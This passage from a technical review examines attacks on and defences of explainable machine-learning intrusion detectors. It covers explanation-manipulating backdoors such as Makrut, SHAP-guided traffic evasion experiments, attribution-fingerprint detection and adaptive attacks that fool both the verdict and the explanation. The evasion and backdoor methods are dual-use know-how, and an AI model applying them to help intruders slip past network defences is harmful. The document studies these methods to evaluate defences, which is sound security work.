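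A single trigger also produces only one explanation, which the attacker must choose during training. Noppel trained one image model to respond to four triggers with four different explanations. He also developed composite attacks, which use poisoned training data to plant a backdoor that controls the verdict, then adjust each input at run time to produce an explanation that fits that verdict. On images, these attacks worked about as well as the full backdoor. They require less control over training, but the attacker needs full knowledge of the finished model and must change other features without disturbing the trigger. For flows, adjusting the input at run time resembles the input-only attacks that hardly changed any explanations in Mia and Pritom's tests.

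### Makrut: the same verdicts with different scores

The backdoors described so far target explainers that use the network's internals. Makrut, an attack by Noppel and colleagues, targets LIME, which uses only the model's scores. Buyers usually judge a detector by its hard labels ("benign" or "malicious"), while LIME fits its linear model to the scores behind them. An attacker can change those scores considerably without moving any across the threshold that decides the label.

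The two-feature detector illustrates how much freedom this leaves. Suppose LIME tests four versions of a flow, in which failed logins and bytes sent each have either their real value or an ordinary one, and weights all four equally. The scores are $s_0=0.10$ with both ordinary, $s_F=0.60$ with only the real failed logins, $s_B=0.20$ with only the real bytes, and $s_{FB}=0.90$ with both real. The coefficient for failed logins is then

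$$c_F=\tfrac12\bigl[(s_F-s_0)+(s_{FB}-s_B)\bigr]=0.60,$$

and the corresponding coefficient for bytes, $c_B$, is 0.20. With a threshold of 0.50, the attacker can lower $s_F$ to 0.51 and raise $s_B$ to 0.49 without changing a verdict. The coefficients become 0.41 and 0.39, so the two features look almost equally important.

The attacker cannot reverse the order of the two coefficients, however, because their difference, $c_F-c_B=s_F-s_B$, stays positive as long as failed logins alone cause an alert and bytes alone do not. This limit disappears if all four versions are malicious, perhaps because of some third feature. The scores can then take any values above 0.50, and the coefficient for failed logins can become negative. LIME's explanations are therefore easiest to manipulate for flows far from the decision boundary, where none of the altered copies changes the verdict.

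The attacker builds such a model by adding a term to the training objective that pulls LIME's explanation towards a chosen target. Mia and Pritom used this method on a small neural network for intrusion detection, with a target that gave the failed-login flag almost no importance. The flag's mean relevance fell from 0.35 to 0.14, which moved it from first place to third, so an analyst who reads the top five features would still see it.

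The detector's F1 score fell from 82.13 to 76.89, so the attack must have changed some verdicts that it was meant to preserve. An acceptance test could catch a five-point loss if the buyer has a comparable model. Mia and Pritom attribute the loss to a high number of categorical features, but their intrusion data had only three, compared with ten in the phishing data and nine in the online-shop data, where the F1 scores hardly changed. The loss is more likely due to the intrusion detector being the weakest of the four before the attack. If more of its records lay close to the threshold, small changes in the scores would flip more verdicts.

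They also found that the original and altered intrusion models had similar score distributions. An operator who monitors only the overall spread of scores would probably miss the manipulation.

Makrut doesn't need a trigger, and in Mia and Pritom's version it changed explanations throughout the dataset. Noppel also describes a triggered version for images, which moves importance from the trigger to the opposite corner. Like the other backdoors, it adds no parts to the model file.

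### Tracing the model and its training data

Noppel lists several ways a tampered model can reach its victim. An attacker can publish it, sell it or substitute it for the victim's model during an intrusion, and a company that trains models for customers can plant a backdoor for later use. Model provenance, a verifiable record of who trained a model and what data and code they used, protects against some of these routes better than others.

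A swapped file is the easiest to catch. When accepting the model, the operator computes a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and later checks the running model against it. This doesn't catch a dishonest vendor, because if the file was backdoored before delivery, the hash will still match. Catching the vendor requires a record complete enough for someone else to repeat the training. The record must cover everything up to the final file, because the DREBIN backdoor took only five additional passes after a clean model was finished, and a record that ended with the clean model would show nothing wrong.

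Even with complete records, a repeated training run may not produce identical weights. An examiner would therefore have to compare the behaviour of the original and retrained models on inputs that may not contain the trigger. Provenance is still the most useful defence because it restricts who can plant a backdoor and leaves evidence of who did. Defenders can use it without knowing the trigger, and it adds no delay to live traffic.

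Records of the training data matter less for these attacks than for ordinary poisoning. Noppel reports an attempt to plant an explanation-aware backdoor using only altered training data. The attacker had to optimise each batch separately for about 100 steps, and every batch the victim trained on was poisoned. The attack sometimes worked, but changing the graphics card model or the order of batches was enough to prevent it. An intruder whose traffic makes up a small part of a training set is unlikely to meet these conditions.

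Makrut is a partial exception, because Noppel and his colleagues also planted it through poisoned data. They added records that resemble LIME's altered copies, with matching labels. For a flow-based detector, many of those copies would contain combinations of feature values that no network produces, so the attacker would probably need to write directly to the training database.

Mia and Pritom suggest federated learning as a defence against Makrut but do not test it. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model, each on its own data, which makes it harder for any one of them to control the result. But it also gives every participant some influence over the model, and Noppel cites published backdoor attacks on this kind of training.

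### Retraining, comparison and the search for triggers

Training a new network from random weights on trusted data removes any backdoor in the old weights. Continuing to train the supplied weights takes less computation but is less certain to remove the backdoor, because the operator's data contain no records with the trigger and so do not directly correct the network's response to it. Fine-pruning, which removes rarely active neurons before further training, may work better. In separate work on code-suggestion models, Noppel found that it was the only tested defence that gave more than slight protection against backdoors.

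Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, designed a defence specifically against explanation-aware backdoors. It concerns batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a signal $Z$ inside the network as

$$Z_{out}=\gamma\,\frac{Z-\hat\mu}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma+\epsilon}}+\beta .$$

Here, $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are running averages of the mean and variance, stored during training, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training on triggered records can influence the stored and learned values. The defence replaces these layers with a different, per-channel normalisation, so the network no longer depends on those values. An operator can do this without knowing the trigger, but only if the network contains such layers and the operator may change its architecture.

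The operator can also train a second, independent detector on separate data and look for flows that it flags but the supplied model passes. A trigger that exists only in the supplied model should have no special effect on the second one. Scoring each flow twice adds little delay, but models without backdoors also disagree. The original DREBIN network missed 30% of malware, so a second network with different mistakes would often disagree with it for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. The operator would have to look for disagreements that share an unusual feature.

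For backdoors that don't change the verdict, the operator must compare explanations. A second explainer on the same model only partly substitutes for a second model. In Noppel's image experiments, a model trained to deceive one explainer often failed to deceive another. When the target was simple gradients, the mean squared distance from the attacker's explanation was 0.120 for that method, compared with 1.517 and 1.613 for two others. But when he included all three in the training objective, the distances fell to 0.05 or less. The attacker must know or guess every method in use, so keeping one secret helps the operator.

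Adding random noise to the inputs was not an effective defence. Accuracy on clean images began to fall at a noise level of 0.25 standard deviations, but the backdoor kept working until about 2.5. Averaging the explanations of 50 noisy copies weakened the attack slightly, but Noppel restored its full effect by training the backdoor against the averaged explanation. Averaging also requires 50 explanations per alert, which is a heavy computing load for a live detector.

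A defender can also search for the trigger, usually by looking for a small change that gives many inputs the same verdict. This search misses a backdoor that preserves verdicts, so the defender would have to look for a change that gives many inputs the same explanation, which takes more computation. For DREBIN, the search would have to find a group of ten addresses among thousands of features. Flow records have fewer features, but each can take many values, and the search might return changes that no packets could produce.

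Comparing a network's parameters with those of an earlier trusted version may help reveal a backdoor. Noppel and colleagues observed that their backdoors changed the parameters considerably more than ordinary backdoors did, although they caution that this does not guarantee detection. An operator can realistically have a trusted earlier version when a vendor sends regular updates, but each legitimate update for new traffic also changes the parameters.

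## Using explanations to choose which traffic features to alter

An accurate explanation can also help an attacker. The attributions for a malicious flow show which features raised its score, and so suggest which ones to alter to make the detector classify it as benign. An attacker who uses the explanation this way has no reason to falsify it.

### From a ranking to a change in the traffic

A detector with 80 features gives an attacker 80 single features to try and 82,160 combinations of three. An explanation's feature ranking reduces these to a few candidates, which matters because every failed attempt on a live network may raise an alert.

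Starting from the complete flow, the attacker needs to know how far the score falls when one feature takes an ordinary value and the other keeps its real one. SHAP's attributions in the two-feature detector, 0.60 for failed logins and 0.20 for bytes sent, are averages, so they do not measure this exactly. An ordinary number of failed logins lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.20, while an ordinary number of bytes sent lowers it only to 0.60. With a threshold of 0.50, only the change in failed logins would prevent the alert, and the attacker cannot make that change without guessing fewer passwords.

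The attacker must also be able to make the change in real traffic, which rules out features set by the protocol or the victim's replies. Changing one feature can also alter others, which may push the detector's score back up. The attacker therefore works down the explanation's ranking to find a feature they can change with few side effects and without stopping the attack.

### Evasion with real packets

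In *XAI-driven Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detectors*, Okada, Jmila and colleagues (2024) tried this on real traffic. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, a neural network. They used Integrated Gradients to explain the detector's false negatives, the attack flows it had missed, rather than its alerts. They took the three features that contributed most to the misses, compared their values in missed and detected attacks, and looked for one that varied fairly independently of the others. They then altered the attack so that its packets produced the value they wanted for that feature.

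A year later, Okada, Jmila and colleagues replaced Integrated Gradients with KernelSHAP, which needs only the detector's inputs and scores (*Xai-driven black-box adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors*, 2025). They attacked two neural networks, one trained on the CIC-IDS2017 dataset and the other on TON_IoT, which has different features. Both were trained further on traffic from the researchers' own test network. The two attacks were password guessing on a file server and cross-site scripting, which inserts script code into a web page. The table gives the share of altered attacks that the detector classified as benign.

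| Attack | 2024 method, CIC-IDS2017 | 2025 method, CIC-IDS2017 | 2025 method, TON_IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 95.7% | 95.7% | 100% |
| Cross-site scripting | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 2024 abstract claims complete evasion, but the later article gives the 2024 evasion rate for password guessing as 95.7%. The altered attacks still worked against the victim.

Protocol rules limited which features the researchers could alter. For password guessing on the TON_IoT detector, they had to skip three of the five highest-ranked features because those features identify the connection or summarise its state. For cross-site scripting on the same detector, the feature they altered ranked fifth. They chose the features by hand from graphs, and acknowledge that this would not scale to large numbers of attacks.

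The test used real packets, but only between one virtual attacking machine and one virtual server on the same network, and the password-guessing traffic in the additional training came from a single tool. A detector trained this way may learn traits specific to that tool's traffic, in which case changing one trait would be enough to evade it. More varied training traffic would probably lower the evasion rates.

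The experiment also lacks a comparison with randomly chosen features, so it shows that the changes worked but not that explanations were needed to find them. The 2025 method matched the 2024 method's rates on CIC-IDS2017, as expected if both explainers led to the same changes.

The attacker in the 2025 study needs more access than "black box" suggests. To run KernelSHAP, the attacker must submit feature records to the detector and read the scores, which someone who can only send packets cannot do. Okada and colleagues concede that real attackers often lack the scores and plan a version that does not need them.

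### How much the ranking adds

*When Explanations Help Attackers* (Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues, 2026) compares altering traffic values chosen with SHAP, an explanation method, with altering values chosen at random. The detector it tests reads six values from each of the first ten packets of a connection, 60 in all, and has an F1 score of 99.96% on InSDN, a dataset recorded in a laboratory network. The researchers used SHAP to rank the values on 100 malicious flows. Altering only the top-ranked value made the detector classify 94 of 100 other malicious flows as benign. On the original 100 flows, trying up to three randomly chosen values, one at a time, succeeded for 54%.

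If three random tries succeed 54% of the time and the tries are independent, a single try succeeds about 23% of the time, since $1-0.46^{1/3}\approx0.23$, and about 11 tries would reach 94%. The explanation saved the attacker roughly ten tries per flow. Those tries take almost no effort for someone with a copy of the detector, but on a live network each failure is an attack flow that the detector flags.

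The weakness that SHAP found may be specific to the dataset. In most benign flows, the top-ranked feature had the same common default value, which no malicious flow had. The detector may have learned to distinguish the machines that generated the traffic, a shortcut that might not exist elsewhere. Mangiacapre and colleagues also changed values in recorded flows rather than sending altered packets. Some of the successful changes were in the second packet of a connection, which in TCP normally comes from the victim.

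*Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks for Network Intrusion Detection* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2025) compares explainers by how well they guide an attack. The detector is a graph neural network, which classifies each flow partly by the flows that share a host with it. An attacker who controls some machines can open extra harmless connections from them, which changes the flows that share a host with the malicious ones without altering the malicious flows themselves. The explainer ranks benign flows by their importance to the detector, and the attacker imitates the highest-ranked ones.

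Galli and colleagues measured the severity of an attack as

$$AS=1-\frac{\text{recall after the attack}}{\text{recall before the attack}}.$$

A severity of 0.40 means the detector finds 40% fewer malicious flows than before. The table gives the averages for CTU-13, a collection of botnet traffic, and for ToN-IoT.

| Explainer | CTU-13 | ToN-IoT |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.296 | 0.126 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.422 | 0.195 |
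| Saliency (plain gradients) | 0.347 | 0.107 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.273 | 0.119 |
| GraphMask | 0.272 | 0.166 |

Integrated Gradients guided the attack best on average, although Saliency did slightly better for one botnet and GraphMask for two kinds of flooding attack. GNNExplainer did worse than random scores on both datasets. Random scores reached about 70% of the severity of Integrated Gradients on CTU-13 and 65% on ToN-IoT, so most of the damage came from simply adding connections.

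Galli and colleagues describe an attacker who does not know the detector's parameters, but in their experiment they ran the explainers on the trained detector itself, with access to its gradients. They also inserted copied flow records into the dataset instead of opening connections. A copied record contains the original server's replies, but the randomly chosen destination might reply differently or not at all.

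### Transfer from a substitute model

These experiments all used explanations from the detector under attack. In *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker who never queries the detector and instead finds changes that fool a substitute model, expecting them to fool the detector too.

The substitute combines neural networks with tree models because changes that fool one type often fail against the other. When the substitute was a simple neural network alone, the attack succeeded against XGBoost in 0.64% and 3.40% of cases on two datasets. While searching for a change, the attacker gives more weight to the models in the substitute that are harder to fool, so that the change works against all of them.

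To choose features, Zhang and colleagues use SAGE, a relative of SHAP that explains a model's accuracy over a whole dataset instead of its score for one flow. It puts a different value into the Shapley formula:

$$v(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[\ell(f_S,Y)\bigr].$$

Here $Y$ is the correct label, $\ell$ measures the error, and $f_S$ is the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are known. So $v(S)$ is the reduction in error from knowing those features. Zhang and colleagues then attack each feature separately to see how easily it changes the model's prediction. They call features that are both important and easy to exploit "non-robust", and alter only those.

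The attack's average success rate was about 70%. On traffic from the Mirai botnet, it evaded ten different detectors at rates between 57% and 86%. An older attack that uses only a neural network as its substitute did better against six of the ten, reaching 99% against one. But its rate was only 12% against a random forest and 18% against XGBoost, compared with 63% and 59% for the new attack, so the new attack's advantage is greatest when the attacker does not know what type of model the defender uses. Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack without the feature ranking. With a combined substitute, adding the ranking improved transfer by 30% on average, but with a single neural network it made little difference against the more conventional detectors.

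The attack's transfer between the two models seems to depend on both relying on the same non-robust features. In one comparison, the attack succeeded 35% of the time when the overlap between the models' sets of these features was 0.42 and 92% of the time when it was 0.50, where 1 means identical sets. Such a large increase from a small change in overlap suggests that other similarities between the models also matter.

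An attacker who knew 10% of the target's features succeeded in 35% to 66% of cases, depending on the detector. With 1% of the training data, the success rate was at least 90%. That 1% was a random sample of the target's own training set, and the substitute was apparently the same type of model as the target, which makes the second result less alarming. An outsider would have to use public data or traffic from another network, which may differ much more from the target's training data.

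Zhang and colleagues also report a test in a "real environment", a laboratory network of 12 servers. The attacker knew 10% of the data and half of the features, and detection rates fell from 92–98% to 5–16%. The traffic came from real machines, but the researchers acknowledge that they altered feature values under constraints and did not modify the packets. Okada and colleagues sent altered packets but needed the target's scores. An outsider would have to work from a substitute for the target and send the altered packets, and none of these experiments did both.

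### What hiding the explanations can achieve

An operator who kept explanations secret would not have stopped Okada and colleagues, who computed their own. They explained attacks that had raised no alert, and a detector that explains only its alerts does not produce those explanations.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) make the same point more generally in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*. They reviewed 25 studies in which attackers used explanations to copy a model or recover private data. Some attacks still work after the operator switches off the explanation output, they found, because attackers can derive explanations from the model's predictions or from a substitute model. Their review excludes evasion, and the studies they cite on explanations that attackers compute themselves mostly concern images. The finding still applies here, since an attacker who has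 copied a detector can run any explainer on the copy. Some attackers may not need an explainer. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) selects features by probing the detector, and reports successful evasion with little interaction.

Secrecy can still make copying a detector more expensive. For a linear model, an attribution is $\phi_i=w_i(x_i-\bar x_i)$, so the attributions for two flows $x$ and $x'$ reveal the weight of every feature in which they differ:

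$$w_i=\frac{\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x')}{x_i-x'_i}.$$

If the explanations assign 4.0 to nine failed logins and 2.0 to five, the weight is the difference in scores (2.0) divided by the difference in logins (4), or 0.5. Finding the weight from verdicts alone would take many more queries. Each explanation reveals less about a complex model, but explanations can still greatly reduce the number of queries needed. Oksuz and colleagues cite an experiment on images of handwritten digits in which a copied network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only labels.

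Restricting access to explanations is most useful where outsiders could otherwise read them, for example on a customer portal or in stored incident reports. An intruder who reaches those reports could learn why the detector flagged earlier attempts. For stored reports, Oksuz and colleagues recommend narrow permissions, encryption, limited retention and access logs. These restrictions make work harder for other staff and outside investigators who receive an alert without its reasons, and for analysts who reopen an old case after the explanation has expired. The analysts can recompute the explanation only if the operator has kept the flow, the model version and the background data.

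Rounding scores gives limited protection. In the two-feature example, suppose the detector returns only 1 for an alert and 0 otherwise. The four values become 0 with neither feature known, 1 with failed logins alone, 0 with bytes alone and 1 with both. SHAP then attributes 1 to failed logins and 0 to bytes, so the ranking stays the same even with this extreme rounding. Rounding hinders attacks that estimate gradients from small changes in the score, because it removes most of those changes. It also makes alerts harder to prioritise, since scores of 0.86 and 0.94 both become 0.9. The operator can avoid this problem by giving analysts the exact scores and rounding only those that outsiders see.

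Distorting the explanations has had mixed results as a defense. In one test that Oksuz and colleagues cite, it changed the copied model's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Other distortions gave better protection against a different attack, which tries to determine whether a record was in the training data. Any distortion strong enough to mislead an attacker may also mislead the analyst.

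Query limits work best against an attacker who computes explanations directly on the target. If KernelSHAP uses 2,000 feature groups and 100 background records, one explanation takes 200,000 queries. A limit of 10,000 queries a day would stretch that to 20 days, although the attacker could accept a rougher explanation or use several accounts. The limit has no effect on a substitute model trained without queries. It also restricts analysts testing how a verdict would change if a flow were shorter or smaller, unless the operator exempts them. Oksuz and colleagues compare defences by leakage and explanation quality, but cite no measurements of how any of these restrictions affect analysts' decisions.

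A defender can also compute the ranking first and remove the features that an attacker would choose. As Zhang and colleagues removed more non-robust features, their attack succeeded less often, and it hardly ever succeeded once all of them were gone. This protection does not depend on secrecy, but features that are safe against one attack may not be safe against another. For example, one feature that Zhang and colleagues classed as robust for botnet traffic is closely related to the one that Okada and colleagues altered to hide password guessing.

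## Detecting altered traffic from its pattern of attributions

Altering a flow to evade the detector usually changes its attributions too, and a defender can try to exploit this. The defender computes attributions for many ordinary flows of each class and learns their typical pattern, called the attribution fingerprint. A new flow is suspicious if its attributions do not fit the fingerprint of the class the detector assigned to it.

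In the two-feature example, the password-guessing flow scores 0.90, and the score with neither feature known is 0.10. Suppose most benign flows also score about 0.10, with both attributions near zero. The attacker alters the flow until its score falls to 0.40, below the threshold of 0.50. The attributions must now add up to 0.30, perhaps 0.55 for failed logins and −0.25 for bytes sent. The detector classifies the flow as benign, but few benign flows have two large attributions that partly cancel, so the fingerprint check flags it.

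### From image signatures to traffic fingerprints

In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) tested this idea on image classifiers. They reasoned that attacks mainly change features that predict the class well but are easy to disturb, so the classification of an altered image should depend more on those features. They computed SHAP values for the neurons in the network's second-to-last layer instead of the pixels, because those neurons represent larger features of the image. Each neuron receives one value per class, which gives a "signature" of 640 numbers for small photographs and 1,280 for handwritten digits.

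Fidel and colleagues then trained a second network to separate the signatures of normal and altered images. Its AUC was about 0.97 on both datasets. The AUC is the probability that the network rates a random altered image as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC stayed about the same when they tested the network on attack methods left out of its training. But none of the attacks tried to produce a normal signature, and they leave that case to future work.

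In November 2025, Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, applied the idea to traffic from Internet-of-Things devices, such as sensors and smart appliances. Their check needs no altered records for training. SHAP gives each record 39 attributions, one for each traffic feature. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it, learns to reconstruct the attributions of unaltered records. It should do worse on patterns that were not in its training data. For a record $x$ with attributions $\phi(x)$ and an autoencoder $A$, the reconstruction error is

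$$s(x)=\lVert \phi(x)-A(\phi(x))\rVert_2^2 .$$

The check flags $x$ if $s(x)$ exceeds 0.02, a threshold based on the 99th percentile of the errors on unaltered validation records.

The data came from CIC-IoT2023, a laboratory recording of 105 devices and 33 kinds of attack. The detector was a neural network that classified each record as benign or malicious. Sharma and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, and used FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, the gradient attacks from earlier sections. For comparison, they used a model with adversarial training, meaning its training data included altered records. Each test had 10,000 unaltered and 10,000 altered records.

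| Measure | Attribution fingerprints | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM records detected | 99.48% | 89.77% |
| PGD records detected | 100% | 92.10% |
| DeepFool records detected | 99.04% | 66.49% |
| Unaltered records flagged (false positives) | 0.45% | 2.65% |

The fingerprints did better than the baseline on every measure, but the paper contradicts itself about the baseline, stating both that it was trained on FGSM records and that both models were trained only on unaltered data. An autoencoder that reconstructs the 39 feature values themselves would be a more informative comparison. In a linear model, the fingerprint is just the feature values, shifted and rescaled by their weights. SHAP may add more in a neural network, but the paper does not measure how much.

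The altered records may also have been easy to detect because they were unrealistic. The attacks changed feature values rather than the packets themselves. Under PGD, the indicator for Telnet, an old remote-login protocol, rose from 37th to 10th in the ranking of attributions, but an attacker flooding a web server cannot turn part of the flood into Telnet and still hit the same service. The time between packets, which a sender can partly control, rose from 33rd to 4th. An attack that changed only this timing would probably be harder to detect than one that changed every feature.

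The rankings also contain an error. The attributions for FGSM and DeepFool are identical for all 39 features, but the check missed 52 FGSM records and 96 DeepFool records. This suggests that the records differed, and one set of attributions may be a copying mistake.

A larger problem for deployment is that the 0.45% may not apply to benign traffic. Sharma and colleagues define the fingerprints as the SHAP values of malicious records. An autoencoder trained only on these values learns the pattern of unaltered attacks, and may reconstruct benign flows as badly as altered attacks. If the unaltered test records were also malicious, nobody has measured how many benign flows the check would flag. To catch evasion, the autoencoder must be trained on the pattern of benign records, because the detector has classified the evasive flows as benign.

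### Attribution drift in sequences of flows

Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026) report much weaker detection in *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*. They studied two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward. Each input was a window of five consecutive flows from the ToN-IoT dataset, and the network classified the last flow as normal or as one of nine types of attack. Both networks were 96% accurate on unaltered windows. FGSM reduced this to 61% for the LSTM and 51% for the GRU, and the strongest PGD attack reduced it to 33% and 35% respectively.

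Maseno and colleagues then compared the SHAP values of each window before and after the attack. They measured the average change per feature and the share of top-ranked features that stayed the same. A simple rule flagged a window if the change was large or the overlap was small. They also trained a logistic regression model that combined six such measures.

| Test | LSTM, AUC | GRU, AUC |
|---|---|---|
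| Simple rule, 100 windows | 0.815 | 0.752 |
| Learned version, 100 windows | 0.884 | 0.871 |
| Simple rule, 2,000 windows | 0.705 | 0.732 |

The larger test used a faster version of SHAP, so its lower figures may be due to the change of explainer as well as the sample size.

A live defender could not use either method unchanged, because both compare a window with its unaltered copy. The defender sees only the traffic that arrives and would have to compare it with a typical pattern instead. Typical patterns vary from flow to flow, so small changes would be harder to notice.

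The AUC also does not measure how well the methods separate altered from unaltered traffic. In the smaller test, Maseno and colleagues counted a window as adversarial if the attack had changed its verdict, and as normal if it had not, although the attack had altered both. They seem to have done the same in the larger test. For the LSTM, they report an accuracy of 0.7995, a detection rate of 0.7209 and a specificity (the share of normal windows left unflagged) of 0.8455. If a share $p$ of the windows counted as adversarial, then

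$$0.7995=0.7209\,p+0.8455\,(1-p),$$

so $p$ is 0.37. The same calculation for the GRU gives 0.47. These match the shares of verdicts that FGSM changed in the main test, 37.4% and 47.0%. The methods were therefore separating successful attacks from failed ones.

Attribution drift was only a moderately good sign of a successful attack. The windows with changed verdicts clustered in the middle of the drift range, while the others spread to both sides, so a large drift did not reliably indicate success. This fits Rajhans and Khawarey's finding that attributions can change while the verdict stays the same.

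### False alarms among a million flows

All these tests used roughly similar numbers of positive and negative cases, whereas altered flows on a real network are rare. If a share $p$ of all flows is altered, and the check detects a share $d$ of them but also flags a share $f$ of the unaltered flows, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}.$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 flows are altered, and a check detects 95% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It would raise 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. The rates that Sharma and colleagues report for DeepFool would give 99 true alarms and about 4,500 false ones, so about 2% of the alarms would be correct, compared with 99.5% in their balanced test. The LSTM figures of 72% and 15%, if they applied to unaltered traffic at all, would give about 154,000 false alarms.

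If the check detects 95% of altered flows, at least half its alarms will be right only if its false-positive rate is no higher than about one unaltered flow in 10,500, or just under 0.01%. A test on 10,000 unaltered records is too small to establish a rate that low. Even if the check flagged none of them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.03%, or 300 false alarms per million unaltered flows.

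The explanation gives the analyst limited help in sorting these alarms. El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested how often LIME identified a feature that an attack had changed. Their protocol-aware version ranked a changed feature first in 15% of cases and in the top three in 38%, compared with 6% and 20% for standard LIME.

Counting alarms by source would help more. If the 100 altered flows all came from one address, about 95 of them would raise alarms, compared with about one in 100 flows from an ordinary address. This would help detect password guessing, which needs many attempts, but not a theft that takes a single long flow. False alarms can also cluster by source. For example, a new backup service might have unusual attributions in every flow and look just like an attacker.

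The operator can also check only the flows that raised an alert. If 10 of 1,000 alerts come from altered flows, the same rates give about 10 true and 10 false alarms, which an analyst could handle. This also avoids computing attributions for a million flows. But flows that evade the detector raise no alert, so this check can find only altered flows that the detector still classifies as malicious, such as decoys and verdict-preserving attacks.

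As a compromise, the operator could add flows that score just below the threshold. Most flows altered by DeepFool would fall in this range, because DeepFool stops once the verdict changes. An attacker who knows about this check would keep altering the flow until its score was well below the threshold.

### Attacking the verdict and the pattern together

Such an adaptive attacker can also try to make the attributions look normal, most simply by behaving more like ordinary traffic. In the linear detector from an earlier section, each failed login has weight 0.5 and the background average is one failed login. If the check accepts attributions for failed logins of up to 1.0, a flow can contain three. An attacker with nine passwords to try can split them over three flows, and the check will not flag any of them on that feature. The defence has some value because it triples the number of connections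 the attacker needs, but it does not detect the attack.

Whatever the model, a fingerprint check cannot flag an attack whose flow record matches that of a typical benign flow. Two flows with identical records have identical attributions if the model and background data are fixed and there is no random sampling.

If the attack cannot be made to look that ordinary, the attacker can search for a change that satisfies both the detector and the check. The best-known evidence that this is possible comes from images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, a different team from the Zhang and colleagues of the previous section, developed an attack called ADV². For an original image $x_\circ$, it looks for an altered image $x$ that solves

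$$\min_x\ \ell_{prd}\bigl(f(x),c_t\bigr)+\lambda\,\ell_{int}\bigl(g(x;f),m_t\bigr)\quad\text{with}\quad \Delta(x,x_\circ)\le\varepsilon .$$

The first term is small when the classifier $f$ gives the verdict $c_t$ that the attacker wants, and the second when the explanation $g$ is close to the attacker's target $m_t$. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, and the last condition limits the size $\Delta$ of the change to $\varepsilon$. The search works better if it first runs several hundred steps of an ordinary attack to find a wrong verdict, and only then adjusts the explanation.

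Zhang and colleagues tested ADV² on two large image classifiers and four explainers of different types, assuming an attacker with full access to the classifier and explainer. ADV² caused the classifiers to misclassify 96% to 100% of images. It also kept the explanations much closer to those of the original images than an ordinary PGD attack did, and the explanations after PGD were easy to recognise as abnormal. When the attacker chose an arbitrary patch of the image as the target explanation, the attack still succeeded against one classifier 99% to 100% of the time.

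They also showed that a detection rate can depend heavily on whether the attacker knows the defence. Feature squeezing is a check that simplifies an image, for instance by smoothing it, and looks for a change in the verdict. Smoothing nearby pixels detected about 99% of the ADV² images for two explainers. After they added the check to the attack's objective, it detected 16.5% and 3.4%, and the explanations remained about as convincing as before. Detection by another kind of smoothing fell less, from about 75% to 52% and 29%. Feature squeezing does not use attributions, but like the fingerprint check, it had high detection rates against attacks that were not designed to avoid it.

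Fidel and colleagues expect an attack on their signatures to be difficult because the SHAP computation is not differentiable, which rules out a direct gradient search. Zhang and colleagues met similar obstacles. They used a smooth approximation for a gradient explainer, much as Noppel and colleagues did with ReLU. For another explainer, which runs its own search for every image, they alternated between updating the explanation and the image. They add that their attack on the gradient explainer extends to DeepLIFT, which Sharma's SHAP explainer is based on. An attack on the traffic fingerprints could therefore use the same method, at least in feature space, although nobody seems to have tried it.

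There is some real tension between changing the verdict and controlling the explanation. Because of the way SHAP attributions add up, a change in the score forces at least an equal total change in them:

$$\sum_i\bigl|\phi_i(x')-\phi_i(x)\bigr|\ \ge\ \bigl|f(x')-f(x)\bigr| .$$

Zhang and colleagues prove a related bound for Integrated Gradients and warn that it may be too loose to prevent an attack. The bound protects a fingerprint check even less, because the check has no record of the flow's original attributions. The attacker can therefore replace them and only needs the new ones to be typical of benign flows, which add up to a low score anyway.

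Later work on images has reduced what the attacker needs to know. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023) reports a high success rate for a joint attack that uses a substitute model and the target's scores, but not its gradients. *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024) describes a generator for a single change that works on many images. Once the change fools the classifier, training concentrates on the explanation. A reusable change would suit an intruder, who must choose packet sizes and delays before the flow record exists. But neither attack had to keep a network connection working.

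Evidence on adaptive attackers is missing for network traffic. Sharma and colleagues give their attacker full knowledge of the detector, but their attacks do not take the autoencoder into account. Maseno and colleagues say they did not test adaptive attackers who know about the explanations, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues write that attacks on their explanations "remain untested". A limited search found no other study from 2025 or 2026 that tested an adaptive attacker against an attribution-based check on network traffic, though one may exist. Kuppa and Le-Khac's joint attack of 2020 used security data but did not have to pass such a check, and Mia and Pritom could not reproduce its verdict-preserving version. The detection rates of 99% and above therefore apply only to attackers who do not know about the check or ignore it.

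### Traffic rules and additional explainers

A defender can reasonably argue that joint attacks are much harder on traffic than on images, because a sender controls far fewer features and many of those depend on one another. If the operator also uses several explainers, the attacker has to fool all of them with the same few features. Mia and Pritom's failed attacks on explanations give this argument some support, but researchers have tested only parts of it.

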